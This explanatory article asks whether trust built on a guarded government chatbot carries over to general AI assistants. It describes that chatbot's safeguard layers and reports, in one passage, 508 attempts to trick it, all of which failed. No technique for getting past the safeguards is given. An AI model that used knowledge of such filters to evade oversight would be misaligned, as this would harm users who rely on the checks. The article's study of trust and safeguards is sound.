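# Does good experience with narrow AI inflate trust in less constrained systems?

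## Trust, reliance and the safeguards around an AI system

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's expectation that an AI system will perform well enough to depend on when something is at stake. People form that expectation partly from experience, and for some, that experience comes from a product with one narrow job, such as a government chatbot that answers only from official guidance. Researchers who study how people use automation ask whether trust built on one system's performance carries over to another, and whether people then trust the second system more than they should.

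In this invented example, which uses real products, a retired teacher lets out a flat in Leeds. In spring 2026 she starts using GOV.UK Chat, the chatbot in the British government's GOV.UK app. She learns from it that the first £1,000 of her rent is tax-free and that new landlords must register for self-assessment by 5 October. Each answer links to the official page. She follows a few of the links early on, finds nothing wrong and stops checking. By November she wants to know how to reduce the inheritance tax on her estate. She asks a general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, because it is on the same phone, and immediately gets a long answer.

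GOV.UK Chat declined to answer the inheritance tax question when Ruby Flanagan, a writer for the British consumer organisation Which?, tried it. The reply was "I cannot give advice" or "I can't answer that". A third attempt produced a notice that the response did not meet the service's content guidelines, and rewording the question did not help.

The two products may have more in common than the teacher knows. According to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the government's guide to the tool, it runs on the same large language model (the program that produces the text) as Claude, Anthropic's general chatbot. Her good months with GOV.UK Chat are therefore evidence about a model that a general assistant may share, but also about much that the assistant lacks.

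### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of how pilots, plant operators and others work with automatic equipment. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. They describe trust as an attitude in which a person expects the system to help with a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting an answer or handing over a task. Beliefs shape the attitude, and the attitude shapes an intention, but the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on.

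People may trust an AI system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. The teacher might trust the assistant's answer and still pay a solicitor, because a house is at stake. Or she might doubt the answer and act on it anyway, because solicitors are expensive. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe both patterns in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. Some people say they trust an AI system but do not use it. In one cross-cultural experiment, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements about as much on the advice of either. Survey answers about trust are therefore weak evidence about reliance. Everett and colleagues also distinguish trust in a system's performance, which is the kind that matters for the teacher's tax question, from trust in its morals, meaning its apparent sincerity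 and good intentions.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and how well the system performs. People can trust a system too much or too little, and Lee and See gave examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

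Overreliance means relying on a system when it is wrong or unfit for the task, and it can happen even when a person's trust is well calibrated. Someone who correctly expects nine in ten answers to be right, and checks none of them, will still act on the wrong ones. So the number of wrong answers people accepted does not, by itself, show that they trusted the system too much.

Lee and See distinguished calibration from resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Suppose a government chatbot gets 90% of a person's tax questions right and a general assistant gets 70%, while the person expects 82% from the chatbot and 78% from the assistant. Trust and performance both average 80%, so the person's calibration is perfect by that measure. But their trust differs by only 4 points when capability differs by 20, so they trust the chatbot too little and the assistant too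 much.

Specificity describes what trust attaches to. With high functional specificity, a person holds separate expectations for a system's separate functions, which might be high for finding a filing deadline and low for planning an estate. With low functional specificity, one expectation covers every function. The extreme case is system-wide trust, where a person treats several automated aids as one unit with one level of reliability. Its opposite is component-specific trust. Lee and See added temporal specificity, or how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. For example, an assistant that answers from its training data may be right about a tax threshold until a Budget changes it.

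A chatbot like GOV.UK Chat makes resolution and specificity hard to acquire, because users rarely see how it handles difficult cases. The Government Digital Service, which built the tool, reports in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that it was 90% accurate, up from 76% at the earliest benchmark, and that it answered 88% of questions within its scope. If the accuracy score covers only the answers it gave, then out of 100 such questions about 79 got an accurate answer, 9 got a flawed one (often just incomplete) and 12 got none. The tool is designed not to answer questions beyond official guidance. The teacher therefore sees the model almost only on questions its builders expect it to handle well, and has little chance to learn how it would do on others.

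### The layers between a model and its user

A model is the trained program alone, and a product is the model plus everything its builders put around it. A safeguard is any of those additions that limits what users encounter. GOV.UK Chat is a good example because its builders have published so much about it. *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists Claude Sonnet 4 as the model in an autumn 2025 pilot and confirms that the government did no training of its own. Any difference between the product and the model alone therefore came from those additions.

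Instructions are the simplest of these safeguards. Builders add standing instructions, called the system prompt, to what the user types. In GOV.UK Chat, the builders use it to tell the model to base answers only on GOV.UK guidance and to follow the site's style. They also ask the model to ignore its training data. A model can fail to follow such instructions, which is one reason to have other safeguards.

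GOV.UK Chat also draws only on permitted sources. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. The builders remove those that are likely to contain personal data or do not suit a chatbot, which leaves about 100,000. Software splits these into about 700,000 passages and, for each question, fetches the ones closest to it in meaning. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a further step that ranks more current and relevant material higher. The model writes its answer from those passages and cites the pages they came from. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

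The system filters both the user's questions and the model's answers. Pattern checks reject any question that contains a phone number, email address or card number, and a guardrail blocks inappropriate requests. A router, which is itself a language model, sorts questions by type so that greetings, requests for advice and questions about guidance are each handled differently. Once the model has drafted an answer, another language model checks it for advice, tone and quality, and the user sees it only if it passes. Flanagan's failed attempts probably triggered both the input and output filters. "I cannot give advice" seems to have come from the router, while the notice about content guidelines suggests that the model wrote an answer and the output filter blocked it.

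These filters seem to work against deliberate attack. The Government Digital Service counted 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an improper response during its two pilots, and reported that all of them failed. The filters also constrain the design. Users wait an average of 10.7 seconds for an answer, and the agency would have to redesign some guardrails before it could show text as the model writes it.

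Human review is limited, and nobody reads an answer before the user does. Staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the web pilot, and the government's AI Security Institute helped to test the system for weaknesses. Once the product is in use, automated monitoring flags possible problems for people to look at. The "human review" entry in DSIT's record is about the user, who can see the source pages and should check them. The retired teacher is therefore the last safeguard, and she also bears the consequences if she misses an error. Which? points out that someone who acts on a wrong answer still owes the tax and may face a penalty.

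The remaining layer of safeguards limits what the system can do. GOV.UK Chat makes no decisions and takes no actions for users, so it can mislead the teacher about her tax return but cannot file it. According to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, it also has no access to services run by other departments, or to the personal data people provide when they apply for things like passports.

Errors still get through all these layers. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tested the chatbot on tax and advised people to check the underlying guidance even when an answer looks confident.

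### What "less constrained" can mean

A guarded system is an AI product with a narrow purpose and strong safeguards. A less constrained system has wider scope, weaker filters or more power to act. In practice, scope, filtering and power to act can vary independently.

Claude's consumer app has very wide scope, but it also has safeguards. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations, in which about 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, a category that includes navigating government services. Anthropic measures political bias, looks for misuse and directs people to accurate voting information, and it strengthened these safeguards before the election.

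The same model can also run with fewer safeguards in one product than in another, so a test of "Claude" can cover more than one product. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on a nonprofit's test of chatbots' answers about voting. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website, so any missing safeguards may not have made much difference in that case.

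An AI system can gain more power to act while its scope stays narrow. The Government Digital Service is experimenting with AI that completes tasks for users as well as answering their questions. Such a tool could keep to official guidance, retain every filter that GOV.UK Chat has now, and still submit the wrong form. A general chatbot with no access to the service could not make that mistake, so for some purposes the narrow tool would be less constrained than the general one.

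A government's name on a chatbot does not guarantee that its answers are reliable. Singapore government agencies were beta testing a chatbot for official information in August 2026, and said that it does not replace helplines or officers (CNA, *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible*, 2026). The US government's America.gov takes questions on contested medical subjects. Gounder, in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, asked it 37 questions on subjects including autism and vaccines, and found both right and wrong answers.

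### Four claims that can each fail

The worry about the retired teacher is really a chain of four claims:

1. Good experience with a guarded system raises trust in that system.
2. The trust carries over to a less constrained system. (Any such change is trust spillover; it becomes inflated trust only if it lifts trust above what the less constrained system's performance warrants.)
3. The less constrained system is worse in the respect that matters for the task.
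4. People then rely on it more than they should.

The published figures for GOV.UK Chat give little evidence on whether trust in the guarded system grows. In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied, but neither figure measures trust. Users can also overrate their experience. The chatbot's answer to Flanagan about rental income was accurate but omitted that a landlord must choose between the £1,000 allowance and actual expenses. The teacher did not notice the omission and would count the answer as a success.

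Good experience with one AI system will not raise trust in another if people judge the two separately, and one of Everett and colleagues' principles is that people do not trust all AI systems in the same way. Carry-over from narrow to general systems can also fail if people use a general system first. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), which announced the official launch of GOV.UK Chat on 14 May 2026, cites figures from Ofcom, the communications regulator, showing that 54% of adults use AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier. The agency gave this familiarity as a reason to launch. By then, some 7,800 people had used GOV.UK Chat since its quiet release on 26 March. Most British users of AI probably used a general assistant first, and for them any spillover may run from that assistant to the government's chatbot.

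Whether the general assistant is worse depends on the question. The Government Digital Service reports that its tool scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government-related questions, though it made that comparison itself. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested 11 general models on questions generated from GOV.UK pages and found that they seldom declined to answer, wrote at length and varied a lot in accuracy. On this evidence, the general assistant looks like the worse choice for the rent question. For the inheritance tax question, an assistant that is usually right might be better for the teacher than no answer, provided she checks what it tells her.

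She may well check, and then the last claim in the chain fails, however inflated her trust is. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking it, makes this less likely. If each of the four claims held in 70% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 24%. The claims are probably not independent, since a person whose trust carries over easily may also seldom check, which would raise the figure.

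The last claim can be true even if the earlier ones are false. A fluent, confident answer might persuade the teacher even if she had never used GOV.UK Chat, so evidence that people overrely on general assistants does not show that using guarded systems caused the overreliance. To show that, researchers would have to compare people who had used the guarded system with similar people who had not.

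## When carrying trust from one system to another is reasonable

The general assistant may run on the same model as GOV.UK Chat, so the retired teacher would be ignoring useful evidence if she disregarded her months of good experience with the chatbot. Whether she trusts the assistant too much depends on how much trust she carried over and how good the assistant is, and some standard statistics can measure both.

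### Learning a success rate

Suppose a person wants to estimate how often a system gives a good answer. She starts with a rough guess and adjusts it as she sees answers. The Beta-Binomial model describes how an ideal learner would do this. It represents her belief as a Beta distribution, a curve over success rates from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape and act like counts of good and bad answers she has already seen. Each new good answer adds 1 to α, and each new bad one adds 1 to β. Her estimate of the success rate is α/(α + β).

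Someone who starts with a Beta(2,2) prior expects a 50% success rate but holds that view weakly, as if she had seen two good answers and two bad ones. If she then sees 49 good answers and 1 bad one, her distribution becomes Beta(51,3) and her estimate rises to 51/54, or about 0.94. Someone who starts with Beta(20,20) also expects 50%, but the same 50 answers raise her estimate only to 69/90, or about 0.77.

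*On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) gives this formula as a basic model of trust built from past interactions. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) fits a version of it to each person's trust in an automated threat detector over 100 trials. The starting counts represent the person's experience with automation in general, so the model includes some spillover before the first trial. It also has separate weights for successes and failures, estimated from the data, which allows for people who lose trust faster than they gain it.

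### Counting evidence at a discount

The model so far covers one system. Statisticians often have to estimate several related success rates at once. A tutorial for Stan, a program for fitting statistical models, compares ways to do this using 18 baseball players from the 1970 season, each of whom had batted 45 times. Complete pooling assumes that all the players are equally good, which gives everyone a hit rate of 0.27. No pooling treats the players as unrelated, so Roberto Clemente, with 18 hits, gets 0.40. Over the rest of the season Clemente got 127 hits in 367 attempts, or 0.35, which is between the two estimates.

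Partial pooling is meant to reach that middle ground. Each player's estimate also uses the other players' results, but at a reduced weight, which falls further the more the players seem to differ. Medical researchers do the same when they test a drug on several subtypes of one disease. R-universe's *Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Binary Responses* explains that good results in one group of patients raise expectations for the others.

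People seem to do something similar with machines. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), Soh, Xie and colleagues showed 32 people a household robot succeeding or failing at two tasks, and asked before and after how much they trusted it with other tasks. Trust changed for both similar tasks, such as picking up a different object, and different ones, such as crossing a room, but it changed more for the similar tasks. The researchers found the same pattern with a simulated self-driving car.

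No pooling, which means ignoring experience with one task or system when judging another, is correct only if success in the first is no evidence about success in the second. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses no pooling as its rational benchmark, so an ideal user's trust resets fully between unrelated tasks. That benchmark seems too strict for two products that share a model.

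The simplest discount gives each guarded session a fixed weight, w, between 0 and 1. A person who started with a Beta(2,2) prior and saw 49 successes in 50 guarded sessions would expect the less constrained system to succeed at a rate of (2 + 49w)/(4 + 50w).

### Spillover and inflation in numbers

Here, A is the guarded system and B is the less constrained one. Spillover is the average estimate of B's success rate among people given good experience with A, minus the average among people given no such experience. Inflation is a person's estimate of B's success rate minus the true rate.

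Inflation and spillover can each occur without the other. Suppose B succeeds 85% of the time. If people expect it to succeed 90% of the time whether or not they have used A, their trust is inflated by 5 points, but there is no spillover. If using A raises their estimate of B's success rate from 50% to 80%, the spillover is 30 points, but their trust is still too low.

Now suppose the model behind both systems gives a wrong answer 15% of the time. In A, safeguards turn 90% of those errors into something acceptable, such as a corrected answer or a polite refusal. Users of A therefore see errors about 1.5% of the time, and one bad session in 50 is typical. B has no safeguards, so it succeeds 85% of the time.

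| Weight on guarded sessions | Belief about B | Spillover | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (w = 1) | 0.94 | +0.44 | +0.09 |
| Half (w = 0.5) | 0.91 | +0.41 | +0.06 |
| None (w = 0) | 0.50 | 0 | −0.35 |

If the person gives her experience half weight, she overestimates B slightly, but she would underestimate it by much more if she ignored that experience. Most of the spillover in this example improves her calibration.

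That result depends heavily on the starting point. Someone with a Beta(8,2) prior expects 80% from AI systems. If she ignored her guarded sessions, her estimate would be only 5 points too low, but giving them half weight would raise it to 93%, 8 points too high. So carrying trust over helps people who start out sceptical but can hurt those whose starting expectation is roughly right.

A small overestimate can also matter more than a large underestimate. Suppose the teacher checks answers from any system she expects to be right less than 90% of the time. If she estimates 91%, she stops checking a system that is wrong 15% of the time. If she estimates 50%, she checks everything, which wastes her time but catches errors.

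### How large the discount should be

In the example, the person's belief would be correct if she gave her guarded sessions a weight of about 0.22, so that all 50 counted as about 11 sessions with B. If she gave them full or half weight, more good experience would make her calibration worse. With either weight, after thousands of guarded sessions she would expect B to succeed about 98.5% of the time.

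Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived a formula for how much old data should count when the new situation may differ. For a single success rate, the best weight is 1/(2ND + 1), where N is the number of old observations and D measures how far the old success rate is from the new one. Old data count in full if the two rates are the same (D = 0), but if they differ at all, the old data never count for more than 1/(2D) observations, however many the person collects.

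With success rates of 0.985 and 0.85, D is about 0.11. The best weight for 50 guarded sessions is then about 0.08, so they count as roughly 4 sessions with B. Even a million guarded sessions would count as no more than 4.5. Both figures are lower than the 11 sessions above because Reznik scores predictions over a long run of new observations, during which the person keeps learning, and a belief based on a lot of old evidence changes slowly.

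The worked example shows the same effect. Suppose the person can tell whether each of B's answers is right, and B performs at exactly its average. At first, someone who gave the guarded sessions full weight is much closer to the truth than someone who ignored them. After about 15 sessions with B, the person who ignored them is closer, and after about 74 she is also closer than someone who gave them half weight. Carried-over trust is therefore most useful at the start and most harmful where people get little feedback. The teacher gets almost no feedback on an inheritance tax plan, because its errors may surface only after her death.

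The formula also needs a value for D, which the teacher can't work out. Reznik points out that a rough guess is good enough, because doubling the best weight does little harm. But someone who doesn't know safeguards exist would probably guess D is close to zero.

### Rare harms

Ordinary errors are common enough for users to learn about them from experience, but serious harms, such as advice that leads to a large penalty, may be too rare for that.

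If a person has 300 sessions and sees no serious harm, the harm rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 clean sessions is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Under the statistical rule of three, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for an event's rate is about 3/n after n trials with no event. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug safety specialists use this rule when a side effect has not appeared in clinical trials.

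The rule also applies to the 508 attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat, all of which failed. If those attempts were typical and independent of one another, the true success rate could still be about 0.6%.

That limit covers only the system with its safeguards on. Suppose a filter stops 95% of serious harms, so one in 20 gets through. If the rate of serious harm is up to 1% with the filter, it could be up to 20% without it. To lower the limit for the system without the filter to 1%, the person would need 6,000 sessions with the filter on and without serious harm, which would take her 115 years at one a week.

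These limits are upper bounds. The true rates may be far lower, but a clean record does not rule out rates as high as these. The record may also omit errors that nobody noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The teacher stopped following the links to official pages early on, so she would have missed most errors that had not yet caused her problems.

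### Why unseen safeguards cause the error

A guarded system's visible error rate is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that get past the safeguards. A user who sees errors 1.5% of the time could be using a model that is wrong 1.5% of the time with no safeguards, one that is wrong 15% of the time with safeguards that catch 90% of errors, or one that is wrong 30% of the time with safeguards that catch 95%. These cases would look the same to her however many sessions she had, so she could not learn from them how often the model alone is wrong.

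Ordinary partial pooling does not solve this. The method R-universe describes treats the patient groups as exchangeable, which means that nobody has a reason in advance to expect one group to do better than another. But someone who knew about the safeguards would expect B to do worse than A. The sensible correction is to lower the estimate for B, which a discount alone does not do.

Knowing exactly how good the safeguards are would mainly show her how little she has learned about the model, because they remove most of the errors she would need to see to judge it. One error in 50 sessions is compatible with a visible error rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 10.6%. If the safeguards catch 90% of errors, the model's own error rate is ten times higher, which could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 100%.

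The teacher can see when GOV.UK Chat declines a question, but not when a safeguard replaces a bad draft with a good one or fetches the right page before the model writes anything. If every caught error in the example became a refusal, and she counted every refusal as a failure, she would see a success rate of 85% and would not overestimate B. If she left refusals out of the count, she would see about 98%.

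In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether people allow for information they do not see. Participants estimated the average of six numbers between 50 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers that agreed with their guess, but often left out some that disagreed. Suppose someone saw 130, guessed "above", and then saw 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130, but the two missing numbers must both be below 100 and have an expected value of 70 each, so the best estimate is 110.

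Many participants averaged the numbers on the screen, even though they had answered questions showing that they understood the computer's rule. A control group, which saw a 70 in place of each missing low number, had the same information and gave less biased estimates. Among participants whose answers followed a stable rule, 87% either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. A simple reminder to think about the missing numbers cut the neglect by about half, which suggests that many people had not thought of them. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports strong evidence of similar neglect in an investment game where people learned from other people's results.

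Most chatbot users are probably worse placed than Enke's participants, because nobody has explained the filters to them.

Other experiments are more encouraging. Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, showed two groups of students the same 20 small birds from an imaginary island, all with an invented trait called plaxium blood. They told one group that only small birds had been sampled, for lack of time, and the other that the sample contained only animals that had tested positive for the trait. The second group was less willing to believe that other animals had plaxium blood, which was reasonable because if others had it, some should have turned up in the sample. The students took into account why other animals were missing.

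The same reasoning applies to the inheritance tax question that GOV.UK Chat would not answer. The teacher can infer little about the model from the refusal if she thinks the government has chosen not to give advice, but if she thinks the chatbot answers whatever its model handles well, she has reason to be wary of asking the same model elsewhere.

The two sets of results are consistent if people can reason about missing evidence when they think of it, but often don't think of it. The bird experiments gave the students the reason animals were missing, whereas Enke's participants had to remember to account for the missing numbers while doing arithmetic.

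### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A survey comparing people who use government chatbots with people who don't could not settle the matter, since people who already trust AI may be more likely to try one. Researchers would need to assign the experience at random, and they could adapt Enke's design to separate the effect of unseen safeguards from the effect of good experience in general. They could divide people into four groups:

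1. The first group spends the time on a quiz without AI.
2. The second group puts 50 questions to a guarded system and gets 49 good answers and 1 bad one. Seven of the good answers are silent corrections of the model's mistakes.
3. The third group sees the same 50 answers, but the screen marks the seven corrections and shows the original drafts.
4. The fourth group has the same experience as the second. Afterwards, the researchers tell them that a filter corrected about one answer in seven.

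All four groups then move to an assistant that uses the same model without the safeguards and is right 85% of the time. They hear the same description of it, including that the model is the same. Before seeing any of its answers, participants predict how many of its first 100 will be right, and they earn more the closer their prediction is. For each question, they then choose whether to accept the assistant's answer or pay a small fee to check it, so the experiment measures reliance as well as trust.

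Spillover is the second group's average belief minus the first group's. Inflation is the second group's average belief minus 0.85. The effect of hiding the safeguards is the second group's average belief minus the third's. An ideal learner who starts at Beta(2,2) and uses half weight would expect 0.91 in the second group and 0.79 in the third, where she can count the model's original mistakes. If answers within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 45 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting this 12-point gap. If half the people in the third group ignored the corrections, the researchers would need about 175 per group.

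Seeing seven wrong drafts on a screen might lower trust because the drafts are vivid, whatever people infer from them. The fourth group gets similar information in a single sentence, which guards against this explanation. The sentence may also work if people read it afterwards. In *Changing your mind about the data* (Hayes, Pham and colleagues, 2024), people revised their conclusions when they learned only afterwards how a sample had been chosen. An earlier study by Ransom and colleagues found that late explanations made little difference, but it used unfamiliar materials, such as rocks from an invented planet.

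A fifth group could use a guarded system that often fails, to test whether distrust carries over more strongly than trust. If the second group answered much like the first, the argument for worrying about spillover would fail at this step, however good the guarded system had been.

An hour-long laboratory study doesn't reproduce months of use at home well. A government could test spillover more realistically by giving a random half of an app's new users early access to its chatbot, then asking both halves several months later how much they trust general assistants.

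## How trust moves between tasks within one assistant

Spillover is easiest to study when only the task changes. Suppose the retired teacher had asked the general assistant both of her questions, first about rent and then about inheritance tax. The name, screen and model would stay the same, and she would only have to judge whether a system that handles one kind of question well also handles another. If experience with one task barely affects trust in another in that case, experience with a government chatbot probably affects trust in a separate product even less.

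### One assistant, three levels of accuracy

Biswas and colleagues tested this with 240 American adults and 7,200 rounds of questions. Participants worked with a single AI assistant on three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatically correct, planning one-day trips and answering everyday questions about photographs. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on photographs. They rotated the order so that each task came first, second and third equally often.

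Each task had ten rounds. Before the first, participants estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the assistant would get the next answer right. In every round they either answered the question themselves or handed it to the assistant. The screen then showed the assistant's answer and the correct one, and participants revised their estimate. They could earn a bonus of up to £3 for good performance.

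Participants' estimates of the assistant's accuracy carried over from task to task. Someone who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher than another participant's started the next about 3 points higher. Participants also had little idea beforehand which tasks the assistant would be good at. Among people who had finished the previous task with the same estimate, starting estimates for the three tasks differed by less than 3 points on average, although the assistant's real accuracy differed by up to 60 points. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had low functional specificity, at least until they saw some answers.

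Within each task, people learned in the right direction but slowly. To measure this, the researchers asked participants beforehand what they would believe if the assistant's next answer was right and if it was wrong. Someone at 60% who says she would move to 64% after a right answer or 54% after a wrong one is behaving as if she had already seen nine answers. An ideal learner starting from there would rise by 4 points after a correct answer. Participants' actual estimates moved about half as much as this method predicts (0.52 of the ideal step).

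That figure excludes more than half of the rounds because many participants' hypothetical answers broke the method's rules, for instance by moving the wrong way. But looser rules, which kept most of the rounds, gave very similar figures of 0.47 to 0.49.

Because people learn slowly, a run of good answers raises their trust less than it would raise an ideal learner's, so they have less trust to carry over to the next task. But the trust they do carry over also takes longer to wear off. Suppose someone starts the grammar task expecting 80% accuracy, and holds that belief as strongly as if it were based on nine earlier answers. After ten rounds, in which the assistant gets three right, an ideal learner would expect 54%. Someone who adjusts half as much would still expect 67% from an assistant that is right 30% of the time. These participants also saw the correct answer after every round, which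 users of a real assistant seldom do.

People's beliefs about the assistant also predicted whether they handed it the next question. An estimate 10 points higher went with about 20% higher odds of doing so. Among people with equal beliefs about the assistant, those who were 10 points more confident in themselves had about 14% lower odds. The researchers measured these beliefs but did not manipulate them, so some other trait could explain both the belief and the choice. Still, the pattern fits the usual account, in which trust leads to reliance unless people think they can do better alone.

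### Optimism or spillover

The 3-point carry-over could arise in two ways. Experience with one task might change what people expect from the next, which would be spillover. Or some people might be more optimistic about AI than others. They would give high estimates at the end of the first task and the start of the second, even if the first had no influence on the second.

Optimism clearly plays some part. Before they started, participants filled in a questionnaire about their general willingness to trust automation. Those who scored one point higher on its five-point scale gave starting estimates that were 8.4 points higher on average.

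Biswas and colleagues tried to allow for such differences by giving each person an individual baseline in their main analysis. But that technique, a random-intercept model, assumes that people's baselines are unrelated to the estimates they finished the previous task with. Optimists break the assumption, because they have high baselines and also finish high. The adjustment therefore removes only some of the optimism. The paper's appendix contains several other estimates, and they differ a lot:

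| Comparison | Difference in the next starting estimate |
|---|---|
| Closing estimate 10 points higher, all participants pooled | 4.3 points |
| The same, with an individual baseline for each person | 3.0 points |
| The same, comparing each person only with herself | 0.4 points (not significant) |
| Previous task 60 points more accurate | 5.3 points |

The first three rows seem to count against spillover. Less spillover remains as the analysis controls more strictly for differences between people, and there is almost none when it compares each person only with themselves.

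However, the within-person figure is probably too low. It relies on two starting estimates per person, for the second and third tasks. Suppose a participant happens to start her second task with an unusually high estimate. Some of that excess persists, so her closing estimate for the task is also high. By the third task, her starting estimate is back to normal. Her closing estimate has then risen from the first task to the second, while her starting estimate has fallen from the second to the third. This looks like negative carry-over and offsets some of the real carry-over.

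The bias could be large. Suppose starting estimates vary at random with a standard deviation of 15 points, half of each random deviation remains at the end of the task, and changes in closing estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points. The within-person figure would then be about 1.8 points too low, and a true carry-over of 2.2 points would appear as 0.4. These inputs are guesses, but the example shows that a result near zero doesn't rule out a modest carry-over.

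The last row of the table is better evidence because the researchers randomised the order of the tasks, so optimists were no more likely than pessimists to have just done the accurate task. People who had just seen 90% accuracy started the next task about 5 points higher than people who had just seen 30% (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 8), and the experience itself probably caused the difference.

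So there is some spillover, but it is small. A 60-point difference in accuracy changed participants' next expectation less than a one-point difference on the trust questionnaire did, even though they saw the correct answer every time. The effect on reliance would be smaller still. If the link between belief and delegation holds, a 5-point increase in belief would raise the chance of handing over a question from 50% to about 52%.

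Biswas and colleagues instead concluded from the accuracy data that subjective impressions, not objective performance, shape later expectations. Their reason was that the previous task's accuracy no longer predicted those expectations once the analysis also included people's closing estimates. But accuracy can affect later expectations only by changing what people believe. Holding those beliefs constant removes that route, so the analysis would find almost no effect of accuracy even if spillover were strong.

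The 5-point figure may understate the effect of seeing a good task instead of a bad one, because it combines people starting their second task with people starting their third. By the third task, everyone had seen both of the other levels of accuracy, only in a different order. The cleanest comparison would use only second tasks, where about 40 people came to travel planning from grammar and about 40 came from photographs. Accuracy was also tied to the task, with grammar always scoring worst, so participants may have reacted to the kind of mistake as well as the number, especially if they thought grammar should be easy for a computer.

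The paper does not directly report how much of a change in belief carries over to the next task, but its other coefficients suggest that a 60-point difference in accuracy left closing estimates roughly 30 points apart. If so, a little under a fifth of the difference in belief carried over. That is less than the three-tenths in the main result but well above the within-person figure.

### Whether people should start afresh

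The experiment's benchmark of a full reset is probably too strict, even for tasks as different as grammar and travel planning. Participants knew they were using the same assistant throughout, and a developer that was careless with one function may well have been careless with the others. Nobody had told them that researchers had set the three scores by hand. Under the pooling model described earlier, an ideal learner would carry over some trust from one task to the next.

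The design also made carry-over look worse than it usually would be. Every participant saw all three levels of accuracy, so any task after the least accurate one had to be better. The next task averaged 75% after grammar, at 30%, and 45% after photographs, at 90%. A participant who knew this should have lowered her expectations after a good task and raised them after a bad one. In real assistants, strength in one area is probably a sign of strength in others more often than a sign of weakness. The experiment therefore shows that people carry expectations over, but it can't show that they are generally wrong to do so.

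A fairer test would establish how much trust should carry over between tasks. Researchers could invent a large set of assistants, some good at most tasks and others good at only one, and show participants a sample of their scores. Each participant would then use one assistant drawn from the same set. Researchers could use the scores to calculate how much an ideal learner would infer from one task about the next, then check whether participants carried over too much trust or too little.

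The ideal amount of carry-over presumably depends on how similar the tasks are. Actual carry-over depended on similarity in the robot experiments by Soh and colleagues. Those experiments compared each person's trust before and after, so a fixed level of optimism could not have produced the change. Grammar, travel and photographs have much less in common than two household chores do, which may be why trust in one had so little causal effect on trust in the others.

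### Errors that spread between similar tasks

*Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) used tasks that were much more alike than those in the three-task experiment two years later. Its 611 participants played farmers who had to predict how much water two fictional crops would need, given the day's sunshine, temperature and wind. For one crop, they got a useful hint to watch the wind and ignore the temperature. For the other, they had to work out the rule themselves, and most did badly.

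Participants first studied 20 past rounds, with the AI system's predictions and errors for each crop, and then made ten practice predictions with feedback. In the ten rounds that counted, they chose for each crop whether to use their own prediction or the AI's. The researchers gave some participants an AI that made the best possible predictions for both crops, and others an AI that was just as good on one crop but made large errors on the other.

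People delegated the easy crop more often when the AI was also good at the hard one, so they weren't judging the two tasks separately. They delegated 46% of their easy predictions when the AI was good at both crops, compared with 35% when it was bad at the hard crop. In a second version of the experiment, in which the weather's random effects were rare but large, the figures were 52% and 41%. Delegating less reduced accuracy, because the AI was excellent on the easy crop in every group, and people's own predictions were on average five to seven units further from the truth than the AI's.

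The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so personal optimism can't explain the 11-point gaps. Erlei and colleagues describe the result as errors on one crop reducing delegation on the other, but it is equally possible that success on the hard crop increased delegation on the easy one. The worry that good experience with guarded systems inflates trust in less constrained ones depends on this second kind of spillover. To separate the two explanations, the experiment would need another group that saw the AI predict only the easy crop.

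In the version with rare but large random effects, the AI's errors on the hard crop did not significantly change how accurate people thought it was on the easy crop, or how confident they were in it there. But they rated the system as less trustworthy overall and delegated less to it. It seems that people can have a fairly accurate view of what a system does well and still act on a general feeling about it.

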